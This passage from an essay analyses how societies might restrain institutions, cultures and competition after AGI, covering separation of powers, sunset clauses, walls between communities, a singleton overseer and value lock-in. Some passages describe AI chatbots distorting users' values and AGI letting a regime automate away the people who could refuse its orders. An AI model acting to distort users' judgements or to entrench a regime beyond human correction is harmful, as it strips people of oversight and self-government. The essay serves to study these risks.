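*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the loss might come about. Institutions would come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and hand more decisions to AI. People would then lose the skill to make those decisions, and eventually be unable to challenge the ones AI makes. Each step is plausible, but people can interrupt the process. Since 2013, for example, the American aviation regulator has urged airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand, because reliance on autopilots was eroding the skill.

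Keeping people in their jobs may not be enough, however. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines chatbot conversations that may leave users with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. It doesn't treat deferring to a chatbot as harmful in itself. But if teams of people and AI outcompete people without AI, and the AI distorts the values behind the teams' work, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing part of it.

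*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a loss as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of their civilisation and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Dependence on AI need not lead to either. A town that relies on a machine to run its water supply has lost little influence if the residents can still replace the machine or its owner.

### Rules inside an institution

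Another approach is to design an institution so that its own officers restrain it. James Madison defended this idea in 1788, during the debate over the American constitution, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He wanted the officers of each branch of government to have the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches.

The Supreme Court restrained a president in 1952. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and in June the Court ruled by six votes to three that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. Truman or Franklin Roosevelt, his predecessor from the same party, had appointed all nine justices, and two of Truman's four appointees voted against him. He returned the mills at once, and the strike he had feared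 lasted about seven weeks.

Separating powers helps only if the same people do not control all of them. Suppose a would-be dictator has a one in five chance of capturing each of three branches. If the three chances are independent, his chance of capturing all three is only one in 125. If a single party chooses the members of all three and he can take over that party, his chance may be close to one in five.

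*Sunset clauses* restrain powers that outlast their purpose by making a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Inaction, which usually keeps an old law in force, then ends it. In 2020, after several extensions, Congress let a section of the Patriot Act lapse. The government had once used that section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 shows how supermajority requirements and sunset clauses can fail. It let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94, after police had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and while storm troopers stood in the chamber. It was due to expire in 1937, but by then the government had used its power to remove everyone who might vote against renewal. The parliament, which contained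 only Nazis and their guests, renewed the act that year and again in 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

Legislators also limit size, in the hope that no organisation will grow too strong to control. American law generally forbids a bank to buy another if it would then hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. JPMorgan Chase was already above that limit in 2023, but the law makes an exception for failing banks, so it could buy First Republic when that bank collapsed. The exception is sensible in a crisis, but it may let the largest banks grow with each one.

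Internal rules that make officers check one another suit organisations, but not creeds or arms races, because these have no officers. A government can still use rules to restrain a pattern of incentives if all the parties are subject to it, as when a state limits how much fish can be caught in a bay.

Even in a well-designed state, people have to carry out the rules. The Supreme Court had no soldiers to enforce its ruling on the steel mills. Truman complied partly because he expected officials, company managers and voters to side with the court if he didn't. Under the separation of powers, people can know when to refuse an order and can expect that others are likely to refuse too, which reduces the risk that they will be acting alone.

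### Walls between communities

If a harmful custom can't be controlled where it begins, its neighbours can try to keep it out. Hanson, whose worry about cultural drift is partly about the loss of separate cultures, suggested a way to think about this in 2020. He imagined people living in the human quarter of a huge city full of aliens whom they can neither understand nor fully trust. The quarter has a *garden*, the rich inner life that its residents care about most. The quarter is also part of a *world*, the city as a whole, which needs some common arrangements to keep the peace. Between the garden and the world is a *wall*, made up of all the ways residents deal with outsiders.

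Hanson thinks little can be said in general about gardens, because each depends on the people who live there. But communities with very different gardens might use similar walls, meaning sets of rules for dealing with strangers. A community could shut strangers out completely, or it could pay them only for results. If residents pay an alien doctor only for patients who recover, they can benefit from her skill without understanding her medicine or sharing her beliefs.

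Ramsahoye builds on this with two variables. *Cultural integrity* is how well a community preserves its way of life as members are born, arrive and leave. *Membrane permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Each can be high or low, which gives four possible futures.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | Enclosure: each community keeps its way of life, and nobody can leave | Many distinct cultures, with free movement between them |
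| **Weak cultures** | Collapse: communities lose their identity, and nothing new arrives to revive them | Takeover: one culture replaces the rest |

Ramsahoye hopes for strong cultures with open borders, but describes three ways a single culture could take over. A set of ideas might spread because it is good at spreading, a state might win a race for advanced AI and impose its culture, or everyone might come to admire the same utopia. The last outcome would be a loss even if the utopia were good, because people would never discover other good ways to live.

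The table helps show the opposite dangers, but it describes a whole civilisation by a rough average of its cultures. A culture that takes over the world must be very good at preserving its way of life, so takeover requires one strong culture among many weaker ones. The two variables are also not independent, since open borders may weaken a culture.

Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of Ramsahoye's article, calls this the *symmetry problem*. A community can protect itself from takeover by closing its borders and filtering what its members read. The same measures trap its members, silence dissent and keep out criticism that might improve it. Communities may adopt ever stronger defences just to survive, even without a tyrant to impose them. Aggarwal concludes that a society can avoid both dangers only if its defences are selective, and that nobody yet knows whether this is possible.

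Japan's isolation from the 1630s to the 1850s helped to keep the peace, but it also denied people the right to leave. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research institute Forethought, cites Jared Diamond's claim that Japan almost completely suppressed guns in this period. Historians dispute how far the suppression went, since many villagers kept guns to protect their crops from animals. With no foreign enemy nearby and one dominant ruler at home, Japan could leave an arms race that European states could not. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government had a strong reason to rearm. The rulers who isolated Japan also banned Christianity and threatened to execute any Japanese person who went abroad and came back.

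A selective wall around a community might let residents leave and write to relatives outside while keeping out paid missionaries. But an official would have to decide which messages count as an attack on the culture, and could include any criticism of the community's leaders. A wall that let in everything a child needs to know about other ways of life would also let in much of what draws people away.

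Isolating a society may also depend on an outside power. India forbids anyone to land on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. The island's few inhabitants attack visitors and may have no resistance to common diseases, but they could not keep out a determined modern state on their own. The ban probably keeps them alive, though it also prevents children there from learning what life is like elsewhere.

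Ramsahoye accepts that someone must enforce walls worldwide. He proposes a democratic world federation that protects free movement, lets people found new communities and contains cultures that try to expand at others' expense. If ideas become easier to spread than to resist, he thinks the federation might have to exclude such cultures or even eliminate them, although the plan began as a way to protect many ways of life.

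### An overseer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that only a body of this kind might be able to control certain forms of competition. He considers a time when minds run on computers and can be copied. In one scenario, people hand more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because this makes them more productive. Eventually the economy thrives but contains no conscious beings to enjoy it. In the other, minds that work all the time outcompete those that spend some of it on friendship, humour and art. These activities may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, but they won't necessarily always be an advantage.

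A small disadvantage in growth can leave a community with a tiny share of resources if it lasts long enough. Suppose half of a civilisation's resources belong to communities that put everything into expansion, and the other half to communities that spend a little on music and therefore grow 0.3 percentage points more slowly each year. After a thousand years the musical communities hold less than 5 per cent of the resources, although nobody has attacked them or persuaded them to give up music.

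Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards. In this example, a tax on the faster communities could cancel their advantage. But the tax has to apply everywhere, because communities that escape it will keep growing and may come to dominate the rest. He therefore thinks the remedy might require an overseer, which he calls a *singleton*. It could be a democratic world government with limited duties, under which people live in many different ways.

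The rationalist writer plex goes further, claiming that only an overseer can permanently hold back such competition. In plex's utopia, the overseer looks after common resources and protects ways of life that don't devote their energy to defending themselves or spreading. But plex admits that the overseer would have to override people when their wishes conflict, for instance if several groups wanted the original Jerusalem.

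People have solved smaller problems of this kind without an overseer. Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for studying shared resources, described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule recorded in 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Villagers could count one another's cows, fine cheats and keep outsiders off the land. A world of rival states has no outsiders to exclude and no official to collect fines, so the same methods may not work in an arms race.

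The claim that only an overseer will work "for good" also depends on how fast selection operates. Selection among today's states is slow and weak, but it would be much faster and stronger among minds that anyone could copy. The case for an overseer is therefore much stronger in Bostrom's imagined future than it is for today's churches and nations, which other methods might restrain for centuries.

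An overseer would itself be a non-person force. Its officers could preserve its purpose by choosing their successors, as Catholic bishops do. Because there would be only one, nobody could compare it with a rival or move somewhere it didn't govern. If it was badly run, it could stay in place until its members or subjects changed it.

*AGI and Lock-in* explains how people might lose the power to restrain social structures. It describes *value lock-in*, in which powerful actors who could once have come to hold many different values end up with only a few and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to lock in a wide range of values for millions of years.

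Past regimes have changed for reasons that AGI could remove. Foreign armies ended Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich after twelve years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Leaders die and their successors think differently, but an AI system can be copied and need not age. New technology can strengthen people with other values, though this matters less if one group already controls nearly everything. Coups usually need help from soldiers or officials, and a regime that had automated their jobs would no longer depend on their loyalty. This loss of dependence on people, described here from the ruler's side, is the same one that concerns Kulveit and his co-authors.

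Digital records could also preserve a regime's values almost perfectly, whereas priests and judges reinterpret a text in each generation. If each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance of being changed by damage, and the regime keeps three copies that fail independently, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 times. With five copies, this falls to about once in 100,000.

The document claims only that lock-in is feasible and doesn't estimate how likely it is. It expresses less confidence that AI systems would keep the same goals as they learned about the world, though it suggests that an institution could regularly restore them to an earlier state. It also doesn't treat all stability as bad, since an overseer that permanently protected basic rights might prevent someone else from locking in something worse. Such an overseer could resist all changes except those that people endorse,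 such as the result of a vote. But the first generation would decide which changes count as endorsed, and a mistake in that decision could be very hard to correct.

An essay in the magazine Palladium makes nearly the opposite objection, that no overseer could stay stable. It argues that values lose their original meaning as the world changes, and that success speeds this up. Americans still value liberty but no longer agree on what it requires. An overseer would also need separate departments, each with its own interests. With no outside enemy to unite them, they would compete for control and perhaps go to war. The organisations the overseer regulated would learn to influence it, as tobacco companies have influenced legislators.

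This is a strong objection to the hope that an overseer will pursue its founders' aims for ever, but the essay goes too far when it calls stability impossible. It relies partly on theorems by Kurt Gödel and others about what formal systems can prove about themselves, but those theorems don't establish how long an institution can keep a policy. The Latin Church, for example, has kept its rule on priests' marriage for almost nine centuries.

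Both objections can also be true of the same overseer. It might keep its monopoly of force for thousands of years while conflicts between its departments changed its aims. People would then lack the protection its founders promised and have no way to replace the overseer.

### Who restrains the enforcer

| Restraint | Who enforces it | What it works against | Who restrains the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
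| Refusal | workers, soldiers, believers | organisations that can't easily replace them | other people, who may refuse to join in |
| Internal rules | courts, legislatures, auditors | firms, states and churches with set procedures | the other branches, backed by people who obey the rules |
| Walls | border officials or an outside power | creeds, customs and rivals from elsewhere | whoever protects the right to leave |
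| An overseer | its own officers or machines | almost anything, including worldwide competition | only its internal rules and the people it still needs |

Refusal doesn't always serve good ends. In May 1974 a two-week strike by Protestant workers in Northern Ireland brought down a government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. The strikers cut electricity supplies, and masked men with clubs stopped many people who wanted to go to work. Nobody had to authorise the strike, and the government's supporters had no comparable control over the power stations.

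The more people a restraint covers, the fewer remain outside it to correct whoever enforces it. A court can stop a president because it doesn't take orders from him, and a neighbouring country can take in people who escape over a wall. An overseer would have no neighbours to take people in. Its founders could divide its powers and give its laws expiry dates, but, as the Enabling Act showed, such rules work only while enough people inside the institution are willing to follow them and able to refuse other orders.

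States could try to preserve people's ability to refuse orders by passing laws, such as one requiring that soldiers and police officers, rather than machines, carry out any order to use force against citizens. A general like Xu Qinxian could then still refuse. But a state with such a law might fear that a rival with automated forces would react faster and fight more cheaply. Each government might then drop the rule, even if it would prefer that all of them kept it, unless they could check one another's armies.
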